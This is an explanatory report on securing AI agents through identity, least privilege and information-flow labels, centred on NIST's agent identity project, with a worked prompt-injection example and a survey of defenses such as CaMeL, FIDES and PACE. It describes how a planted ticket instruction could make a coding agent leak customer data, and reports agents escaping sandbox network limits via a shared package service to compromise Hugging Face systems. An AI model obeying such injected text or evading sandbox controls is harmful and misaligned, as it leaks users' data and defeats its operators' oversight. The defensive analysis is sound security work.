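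Microsoft suggests assuming that an attacker can make an agent do anything a user's prompt could make it do. Under that assumption, how much damage an attacker could do depends on what the agent can access.

Suppose Maya can use 40 repositories, each with 50 branches and three kinds of action, which gives her 6,000 permissions. Compare what the ticket's author could do through an agent with and without the controls from earlier sections:

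| Control | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Access for this ticket only | 6,000 permissions in 40 repositories | Three: read the main branch, and read and commit to the fix branch |
| Tokens for one service each | One stolen token may work at every service Maya uses | A stolen token works at one service |
| Approval for each deployment | The agent can change the live site in seconds | Maya has to approve the build first |
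| Separate identity in the logs | Investigators see only Maya | Investigators can find everything the agent did |

The agent loses 5,997 permissions, but the risk doesn't fall in proportion, because one of the three it keeps lets it change the page where customers enter their card details. Maya might catch a malicious change when reviewing it on the approval page, but people in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues approved about a quarter of the bad requests even with the best design.

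The narrow grant also doesn't prevent the leak in the example, because `failed-orders.csv` is in the repository the agent needs to read. Stronger authentication doesn't prevent it either, since a hijacked agent still has its own key.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) examines 11 real attacks on agents from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Excess privilege contributed to at least six, and in all 11, information flowed somewhere it should not have. These are selected cases, but they suggest that limiting access is not enough on its own.

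### Labeling data by source

Booth and colleagues' fifth area of interest, tracking data flows, addresses the other part. The established method is information-flow control, which labels data and keeps the labels attached as a program uses it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of label for agents. An integrity label records whether the data came from a trusted source, and a confidentiality label records who may read it.

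When an agent combines data, the result gets the stricter label of each kind:

```
trusted + trusted    = trusted
trusted + untrusted  = untrusted

readers {Maya, Omar, Ana} + readers {Maya, Omar, Ben}
                     = readers {Maya, Omar}
```

Before each tool call, software outside the model compares the labels with that tool's policy. For Maya's ticket, the labels might be:

| Data | Integrity | Who may read it |
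|---|---|---|
| Maya's request | Trusted | Developers |
| Ticket 4812 | Untrusted | Anyone |
| `checkout.js` | Trusted | Developers |
| `failed-orders.csv` | Untrusted, since customers typed parts of it | Maya and the support team |
| Comment based on the ticket and the orders | Untrusted | Maya and the support team |

A public comment may contain only data that anyone can read, so the system blocks this one. The model doesn't have to recognize the attack. The labels also let the system take the ticket's author into account, which the agent's tokens couldn't do.

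The integrity labels cause more trouble. If the company forbids the agent to change code based on untrusted text, it blocks the malicious change but also the repair, because the agent learned about the bug from the ticket.

### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025, combines labels with a strict separation between planning and reading. It builds on a two-model design that Willison proposed in 2023, as he explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). In that design, a privileged model plans the work from the user's request and never receives outside text, while a quarantined model reads the outside text but has no tools.

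In CaMeL, the privileged model writes its plan as a short program in a restricted version of Python. For Maya's request, the plan might be:

```
ticket = read_ticket(4812)
code   = read_file("checkout.js")
fix    = quarantined_model("Correct the fault", ticket, code)
save_file("checkout.js", fix, branch="fix-discount-code")
run_tests("fix-discount-code")
```

An ordinary software interpreter runs the program line by line and makes the tool calls. The planted instruction reaches only the quarantined model and can't make the agent open the failed orders, because no line of the program does that.

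The quarantined model could still put malicious code into `fix`, and Willison's original design had the same weakness. In an example from the DeepMind paper, which Willison reproduces, a user asks an assistant to send a document to Bob, whose email address is in the meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes can make the quarantined model return a different address. The assistant then follows the correct plan but sends the document to that address.

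CaMeL addresses this by labelling data. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how the interpreter attaches a record of sources and permitted readers to each value. In Maya's plan, the interpreter records that `fix` depends on the ticket. When the program reaches `save_file`, a policy written in Python checks that record and allows or denies the call. Someone has to write and maintain a policy for every tool, which Willison considers a serious burden.

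### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, according to Narisetty and colleagues. No attack within its threat model succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as much input text and 2.7 times as much output text as the undefended agent. Many companies could reasonably accept completing seven fewer tasks in a hundred in exchange for this protection.

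But only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan along the way. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, built 60 tasks that all do, and that also require the agent to follow some helpful instructions from outside. The results with GPT-4o show the difference:

| Defense | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Spotlighting, which marks outside text | 52.2% | 27.6% |
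| PIGuard, which filters suspicious text | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| Progent, which checks each call against changing rules | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT, which checks departures from a plan | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL completed none of the tasks with any of the four main models tested, even without an attack. AgentDyn shares some authors with DRIFT, the best of the low-risk options in this table, so they had an interest in showing the limits of fixed plans. It is still plausible that CaMeL failed because its plan is fixed. If a test shows that the discount fault is in the pricing library, Maya's agent needs a new plan, because the program written at the start has no line for that library.

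### Later designs

Microsoft's FIDES relaxes the separation. It hides untrusted text from the main model by default, but the agent can choose to read it. The agent's whole context then becomes untrusted, which restricts what it may do next. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced an experimental version in May, with an example much like Maya's. An agent reads a bug report from the public, and the system blocks it from writing files while that report is in its context. A developer can set the system to require a person's approval instead.

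Kolluri and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, extended FIDES with an agent called Prudentia that takes the policies into account when it plans. They argue that comparisons with undefended agents are unfair, because real agents ask a person before most consequential actions. On AgentDojo, FIDES needed up to 1.9 times as many human interventions as Prudentia. Prudentia avoids some interventions by asking the user to endorse a piece of text, which marks the text as trusted. If an email lists ten tasks, the user endorses the email once instead of approving ten actions.

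The tests counted interventions and assumed that people would approve legitimate requests, but they didn't measure how often someone would endorse malicious text. If Maya endorsed the ticket without noticing the planted line, doing so would remove the integrity check from everything that followed.

Other designs change when the check happens. CaMeLoT examines CaMeL's plan before anything runs. It could reject a plan that deploys without an approval step and identify the path that breaks the rule, so that the model can repair the plan. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead checks each call just before it runs, when its exact inputs are known. Across eight benchmarks, PACE had the lowest attack success in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied in another 14, and it reduced task completion by at most three percentage points. However, the tested version can restore a blocked call, so it lacks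 the full guarantee proved for a stricter version.

Narisetty and colleagues ran their own test of Progent with a small open model. Progent reduced the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack designed to bypass it succeeded only 2.6% of the time. But the share of tasks completed also fell, from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task needed about 15 times as many model calls. The researchers work for a company that builds agent-security tools, and they acknowledge that their attack may have been too weak for the result to be conclusive.

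### When sources mix

Labels would be enough on their own only if they stayed accurate throughout a task, and summaries make that difficult. If the coding agent condenses the ticket, three source files and a manual into one paragraph, nobody can tell which source influenced which sentence. The safe choice is to give the paragraph the restrictions of all five sources. After a few such steps, nearly everything is labeled untrusted and almost nobody is allowed to read it, a problem that *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls label explosion.

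More precise tracking may help. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) introduces NeuroTaint, which tries to identify the sources that actually influenced an action. On its creators' own benchmark of 400 scenarios, NeuroTaint scored 0.928 on a combined measure of missed and false detections, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.522 for FIDES. But it analyzes a run afterward, so it would be more useful for investigating an action than for blocking it.

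Labels can also miss what an agent's choices reveal. Suppose the agent posts one of two harmless public comments depending on whether a certain customer appears in the failed orders. Neither comment contains the customer's name, but a reader who knows the rule can tell whether the customer is there. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) points out that FIDES's confidentiality guarantee doesn't cover this kind of leak.

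### When the task depends on outside text

Some tasks require an agent to rely on untrusted text. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) proposes a way to endorse individual values without asking a person. The system first establishes what a value should be, and ordinary software then checks the value on the screen against that. An attacker can make the check fail but can't get a value they chose accepted. The method doesn't work for a request such as "follow the instructions on screen", because the system has nothing to check the instructions against.

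"Fix the bug in ticket 4812" is uncomfortably close to that. Maya could instead write "Make discount codes work at checkout", which gives the system a goal it can check without relying on the ticket. The company could also let untrusted text influence commits to the fix branch, where a mistake is easy to undo, but require Maya's approval before the changes reach the live servers.

A fixed plan doesn't remove the problem either. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The adapted system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. Its plan has to include branches for whatever might appear on the screen. An attacker can't add a branch but can use false information to steer the agent into the wrong one.

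### When labels get lost

Labels also have to start out correct. In Microsoft's release, data from an unlabeled tool counts as trusted and public. If Maya's company forgets to label the bug tracker, the planted instruction will be trusted. The same happens if Maya pastes the ticket into her own request, because these systems generally trust what the user types. Verifying the ticket's author doesn't solve this, since Omar could paste a customer's email into a ticket he files under his own name.

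A correct label may disappear when data passes through a tool that doesn't support labels. Once the agent saves its fix to the repository, the fix is an ordinary file with no label, and the next agent to read it may treat it as trusted company code. PACE checks whether protected values reappear in a later call, including in several encoded forms, but Li, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss a paraphrase or a translation.

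Data can also move through a channel that nobody thought to monitor. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an incident in which OpenAI's agents, running in separate sandboxes during internal training and evaluation, communicated through a shared service for downloading software packages. They used it to get around network restrictions, then compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No outside attacker directed them. Labels inside each sandbox would have helped little unless the package service also enforced them.

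For Maya's deployment, the label would have to travel from the bug tracker to the coding agent, into the repository, and on to the deployment agent and the live servers. NGAC's attributes could store the label within one system, and a transaction token could carry it between agents as one of the details that must not change. The company would probably have to invent the label's format and make sure every tool along the way preserves it.

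## The public comments and what NIST did with them

Galluzzo counts more than 600 formal responses to the concept paper. Commenters emailed them to NIST, whereas CAISI collected replies to its own request on a public docket. Outsiders therefore know the responses only through NIST's account and the letters that senders chose to publish. Those senders may not be typical of everyone who responded, and several sell something that would become more valuable if NIST took their advice.

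SpruceID builds credential software and digital wallets. Khoury and Cerda, who asked for evidence that an approver is a real person, work for Pindrop, which sells tools for detecting synthetic voices. Thornton (2026), in *NIST NCCoE Public Comment*, wrote as the founder of GrokingClaw Labs, which builds identity, validation and monitoring systems for agents. These interests don't make the advice wrong, and people who operate agent systems tend to know where they fail. Thornton's company also runs agents in production, with a separate identity for each device.

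Some well-known letters on agent identity, including those from the OpenID Foundation and AWS, were responses to CAISI's request, not to the concept paper. Two industry groups, the Cybersecurity Coalition and the Better Identity Coalition, also wrote to CAISI, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*. Their points on identity apply to the concept paper too.

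### Extending the old standards or starting again

Booth and colleagues assume that organizations can apply existing identity standards to agents, and Fisher and Galluzzo defend that assumption in NIST's August 2026 post. They accept that the standards will have to evolve but want new agent protocols to build on them.

Replies to CAISI's request support this view. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), a digest of those replies, reports a consensus that NIST's digital identity guidelines are the right foundation but incomplete for agents. Okta, Twilio, Cloudflare and others wanted each agent to have its own identity, with credentials that services can verify, limited permissions, and access that a company can withdraw at machine speed. Okta sells login systems, so it benefits if its customers extend those systems to agents.

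The OpenID Foundation (2026) sees a gap between what people and agents expect from identity systems and what organizations have deployed. If that is the main problem, a new standard would do little for a company that hasn't finished deploying existing ones.

*A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025), whose contributors include people from the Cloud Security Alliance, Salesforce and MIT, makes the opposite case. It calls OAuth, OpenID Connect and SAML, an older standard for company logins, "fundamentally inadequate" for large groups of agents that work together. It argues that these protocols suit people and programs that rarely change, whereas an agent may exist only briefly and depend on several others.

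That criticism is weaker than it sounds, because the concept paper's list includes SPIFFE, which can give a short-lived program its own short-lived certificate, and leaves out SAML. The point about agents that depend on one another is stronger, since token exchange doesn't let a service base its decision on earlier actors in a chain.

The reader from Hushmesh who objected under the August post was also concerned about groups of agents. The risk grows roughly as follows when a job depends on several companies. If each company independently has a 2% chance of a serious breach in a given year, a job that depends on three companies has about a 6% chance of relying on a breached one during that year, and a job that depends on ten has about an 18% chance.

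Hushmesh wants each agent to have cryptographic links, which others can check, to the people, organizations and software it depends on. Maya's company could then see which firms a job relies on and refuse some of them. The links wouldn't lower the 2%, because a valid link to a firm isn't evidence that its staff are honest or its keys are safe.

Another commenter wrote that organizations cannot simply extend IAM to agents because agents are probabilistic, so the same request may lead to different actions. But employees are hard to predict too, and organizations developed IAM largely for them. Agents do act faster, however, and 1Password, a password-management company, responds to that speed with a more practical request for authentication and authorization that adapt in real time as an agent's behavior changes. A policy engine that checks every action can already do part of this if it receives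 useful information about the behavior.

In another reply, David Forbes of BLOCK VECTOR Technologies argued that identifying an agent doesn't establish its authority to take a particular action. He wants the system to evaluate each consequential action beforehand and refuse it if nobody can establish that authority. This is a good rule, but authorization has always been part of IAM, so the rule is an argument for making it stricter and not obviously for a new foundation.

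Two proposals address more specific gaps. In its summary of its comment, SpruceID asks for access policies that an organization signs and other systems can verify. Each service now usually stores its permissions in its own format. With a signed policy, the outside firm that tests the shop's website could confirm that Maya's company wrote the coding agent's rules and that nobody had changed them since. The firm would still have to know what each rule means in its own system, a problem Rich Authorization Requests also have.

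The other gap is data an agent has already received. If Maya's company revokes the coding agent's token after it reads `failed-orders.csv`, the agent can't fetch the file again but may still have a copy. Atsign, a company that sells identity software for agents, commented under the August post that revocation should apply to such copies and that its product does this. That can work only while the data stays inside software that enforces the revocation, so it wouldn't help if the agent had already pasted a customer's name into a public comment.

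The argument about foundations mixes two questions, whether agents are a new kind of actor and whether they need new protocols. Fisher and Galluzzo say yes to the first, since they want agents to be "first-class entities". Okta used almost the same phrase in its reply to CAISI, and Ericsson called agents "new insiders". Treating agents as a new kind of actor doesn't require a company to discard OAuth. The case for extending existing protocols looks stronger inside one organization, which can choose its own standards, while the critics have a better case between organizations.

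### Leaving out other people's agents

The argument for excluding external agents, at least at first, is practical. A laboratory can build and test a system that names and monitors a company's own agents, but it can't name agents that strangers run at home.

In *Re: Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, astral100 (2026) accepts part of this argument, calling the focus on organizations "well-founded", but asks NIST to widen the project by adding identity standards for open networks.

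The argument against this is that outside agents are coming anyway. Suppose a customer named Lena asks a shopping agent to buy running shoes for no more than $100 from the shop where Maya works. She gives the agent her password, and it buys a pair for $240. The shop can't tell the agent from Lena, so it has no reason to stop the purchase and no way to show afterward who made it. Maya's company could follow every recommendation for its own agents and still have this problem.

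Fisher and Galluzzo write that organizations have little or no control over the identity of a consumer's agent and may struggle to tell the agent from a person, especially when the two share a login. They also expect people to keep sharing credentials unless the secure method is also the easy one. Any replacement has to compete with pasting a password into a chat window, which takes Lena a few seconds.

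#### Decentralized identifiers

Astral100 recommends decentralized identifiers (DIDs), a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). A DID is a name linked to a public key. An outside service can check an agent's DID without first creating an account for the agent or using the same login provider as the agent's owner.

Lena's agent might have the name `did:web:agents.example:a7c2`. The second part, `web`, tells the shop to look for a description of the agent on the website `agents.example`. Slightly simplified, the description might be:

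```
{
  "id": "did:web:agents.example:a7c2",
  "verificationMethod": [{
    "id": "#key-1",
    "type": "JsonWebKey",
    "controller": "did:web:agents.example:a7c2",
    "publicKeyJwk": "the agent's public key"
  }],
  "authentication": ["#key-1"]
}
```

The shop fetches this file and sends the agent a random number. The agent signs the number with its private key, and the shop checks the signature with the public key in the file. If the agent needs a new key, whoever controls the website can replace the old one in the file without changing the agent's name.

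The shop now knows it is dealing with whoever holds that key. It doesn't know whether a person or a program holds it, whether Lena is involved, or whether she agreed to the purchase. Anyone can also create a thousand DIDs in an afternoon, so blocking one does little to stop a determined fraudster.

Despite the name, some DIDs depend on a central party. The one above depends on whoever controls `agents.example`. In its reply to CAISI, GoDaddy, which sells domain names, proposed a similar "Agent Name Service" that ties agents' names to internet domains. Other kinds of DID avoid a central party by using a shared ledger or by deriving the name from the key itself, though in the second case a new key requires a new name.

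As a working example, astral100 points to the AT Protocol, the open protocol behind the social network Bluesky. Every account has a DID, and a user can move an account to another hosting company without losing its identity or followers. This is good evidence that DIDs can work on an open network with many users, but weaker evidence that they can work for purchases or code deployments, where a wrong identity can cost someone money within seconds.

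#### Verifiable credentials

A verifiable credential, another W3C standard, could fill in what the DID lacks. It is a signed statement that one party makes about another. Lena's bank might issue this one to her agent, with the bank's signature shown in words:

```
{
  "type": ["VerifiableCredential", "ShoppingPermission"],
  "issuer": "did:web:bank.example",
  "validUntil": "2026-06-30T00:00:00Z",
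  "credentialSubject": {
    "id": "did:web:agents.example:a7c2",
    "role": "shopping agent",
    "mayBuy": "running shoes",
    "limit": "100 USD"
  },
  "proof": "the bank's signature"
}
```

At checkout, the agent presents the credential and proves that it holds the key for the DID named in it. The shop checks the bank's signature, the expiry date and whether the bank has revoked the credential, and can then refuse the $240 pair.

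The credential doesn't contain Lena's name. Flanagan points out that a service can establish an agent's authority without learning who granted it. A shop needs an address to deliver shoes, but a service that sells a digital train ticket might need only the spending limit and the payment.

Shops would have to decide which issuers to trust, since anyone can sign a statement that an agent may spend $100. They would probably accept statements from large banks quickly and from small ones slowly, if at all. They would also have to agree on what a field such as `mayBuy` means. SpruceID has a commercial interest in the subject of its comment, because it builds software for issuing and storing verifiable credentials.

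#### FIDO's work on agents

The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, might offer Lena something simpler, but its work on authenticators for agents is still early.

One possible result would be a separate key for the agent on Lena's existing shop account. She would sign in once with her own passkey, register the agent's key and set a limit. The shop could then tell her purchases from the agent's. If the agent misbehaved, she could remove its key and keep her own. This would suit shops where customers already have accounts, but Lena might have to register the agent's key again at every shop.

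The four arrangements would tell the shop different things:

| What the agent uses | Can the shop tell it is an agent? | Does the shop know the customer? | Does it know the $100 limit? | Can it block only the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lena's password | No | Yes | No | No |
| A DID alone | No | No | No | Yes, until the agent gets a new DID |
| A DID and the bank's credential | Yes, if the shop trusts the bank | Only if the agent reveals it | Yes | Yes, until the bank issues another credential |
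| Its own key on Lena's account | Yes | Yes | Yes, if she sets it there | Yes |

#### Why customers might not want identification

Shops have several reasons to identify agents, and customers may not welcome all of them. Flanagan considers liability perhaps the most compelling, because somebody has to determine who pays when an agent exceeds its budget. A shop could also give a recognized agent a faster way to find products. But it could also turn away agents that compare prices and buy the cheapest shoes without ever seeing an advertisement or an offer to upgrade.

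Identification also threatens privacy. Flanagan gives the example of someone who asks an agent for a flight that suits a medical condition, stays under a certain price and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. Those instructions reveal much more than a list of the airline websites they visited would. If the agent used one DID everywhere, the airline, the hotel and the clinic could combine what they each knew.

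The agent could use a different DID for each service, but a credential tied to one DID would not work with another, so the issuer would have to issue several credentials or use a more complicated design. An agent that a shop had banned could also return with a new DID. Anyone designing a system for consumer agents has to decide how much tracking to accept in order to recognize repeat offenders.

Starting inside organizations is sensible for a first demonstration, both for practical reasons and because employees have less to lose from being identified at work, where their employer usually knows who they are already. But a design that requires every agent to appear in the employer's registry would be hard to extend to Lena's agent later. The project could avoid this by testing one transaction in which an outside agent presents a credential to a company's service, without trying to solve consumer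 identity as a whole.

### Whether identity should include evidence of safe behavior

The Box Commons' *Comment on NCCoE AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) argues mainly that an agent's identity is incomplete without verified evidence of how safely the agent behaves. The Box Commons wants agents to hold a safety certification before acting in sensitive contexts. It proposes that NIST add this to the demonstration as a fourth use case, with a link to insurance underwriting.

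The proposal addresses a weakness, since an agent's certificate doesn't indicate how its model will behave. A hospital hiring a surgeon checks medical qualifications as well as a passport, and a company might reasonably want similar evidence about a program that can change its live website.

Under the requirement, a testing laboratory could run the deployment agent at Maya's company through a set of tasks and attacks, then sign a credential that lists the agent's version, the tests and the results. When the agent requested a token for the live servers, the authorization server would check the credential. If the agent had changed since the tests, or the credential had expired, the server would not issue the token. An insurer could use the same evidence to set a price for covering the agent's mistakes.

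Unlike the laboratory, the insurer would lose money by being too generous, so its involvement might discourage easy tests. But insurers of agents have little data comparable to car insurers' decades of accident records. They could also face many losses at once, since a bad driver affects only one car at a time but a faulty model update can affect every agent that uses the model.

A reader's comment under the August post suggested that agents should have licenses "precisely like automobiles", which runs into the same problem. A person who passes a driving test will probably drive much the same way next week, but an agent may have a new model by then, and the vendor may not have told the company. Retesting after each update would help only if the vendor announces updates and the tests are quick enough to keep up with them.

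A certificate also needs a passing score, but a failure rate acceptable for an agent that schedules meetings may be far too high for one that can replace a checkout page. The tests would also use the laboratory's tools and data rather than those of the company deploying the agent.

SpruceID instead recommends continuously monitoring what agents do and produce. It compares this to intrusion detection, in which software watches a network for signs of an attack. Monitoring can detect changes after certification, but it may not detect a bad deployment until customers are affected.

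SpruceID also compares prompt injection to a presentation attack, the biometrics term for holding a photograph or mask in front of a face scanner. The comparison is useful for testing, because biometric laboratories have established ways to measure how often such fakes succeed. It is less useful for prevention, since a face scanner can reject a photograph outright, while the coding agent can't reject the ticket, which also contains the bug report.

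Evidence about the software around the model may be easier to obtain. Fisher and Galluzzo recommend running local agents inside a hardened "harness", the program that controls what the model can reach. A tester can check whether a harness blocks access to the payroll system far more conclusively than whether a model will never look for it. In reply to Fisher and Galluzzo, a reader said that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and others are working on harness standards, and suggested connecting these with identity requirements.

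The Box Commons is right that a company should consider safety evidence before granting sensitive access. But an agent should keep its name when someone retests it, just as it should when its model changes. The test result would work better as a separate record that expires and that the authorization server can check. The August post doesn't discuss certification, so NIST has not taken a public position on it.

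### From comments to design tenets

NIST's first detailed public response was the August 27 post by Fisher and Galluzzo. They report that organizations and identity vendors agree that agents should have their own identities, and that many vendors are building registries, credentials and delegation tools for agents. They also say that specialists have not yet settled on preferred ways to deploy agents. The lack of agreement matters for the demonstration because an agent on Maya's laptop and one in the cloud need different controls.

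In the post, NIST promised more blog posts, an online resource hub and formal publications, with identity and authorization principles for agents as the next subject. Booth, Fisher, Galluzzo and Tom Clancy published those principles on October 27 in a blog post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. Three of the four had asked the public in February what such systems needed. Because the principles appeared in a blog post, they are not binding.

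NCCoE has also posted a summary of the comments to the resource hub. It has replaced the fixed comment period with a rolling one, in which it publishes material and reviews feedback as it arrives. Anyone can apply to join a "community of interest", a group of professionals who advise the project.

Rolling comments suit a subject that changes this fast. The Model Context Protocol issued a major new version in July 2026, less than four months after the original deadline, so some of the advice NIST received in the spring was out of date by then. But commenters no longer know when a decision is due. This is harder on small organizations, which may have time to write only once, than on large vendors, which can assign someone to follow the project all year.

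The project page now uses the term "SI agents" because of the September executive order on the term "super intelligence". It applies the term even to systems that only generate text and pictures. The concept paper keeps its original title.

### Where the project stands

Galluzzo was scheduled to present the next steps on November 10 at a conference in Maryland. The conference program describes a "planned" NCCoE project, shaped by the comments, to demonstrate the identification, authentication and authorization of agents. It doesn't mention logging, data tracking or prompt injection, which the concept paper covers. These omissions may be due to the entry's short length, but the standards listed in the paper also offer the least in those areas.

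The project page, however, still describes the project as "potential" and lists only the concept paper and the hub as resources.

Ten months after publishing the concept paper, NIST had not released the draft project description, which is part of the first stage of the NCCoE's usual process.
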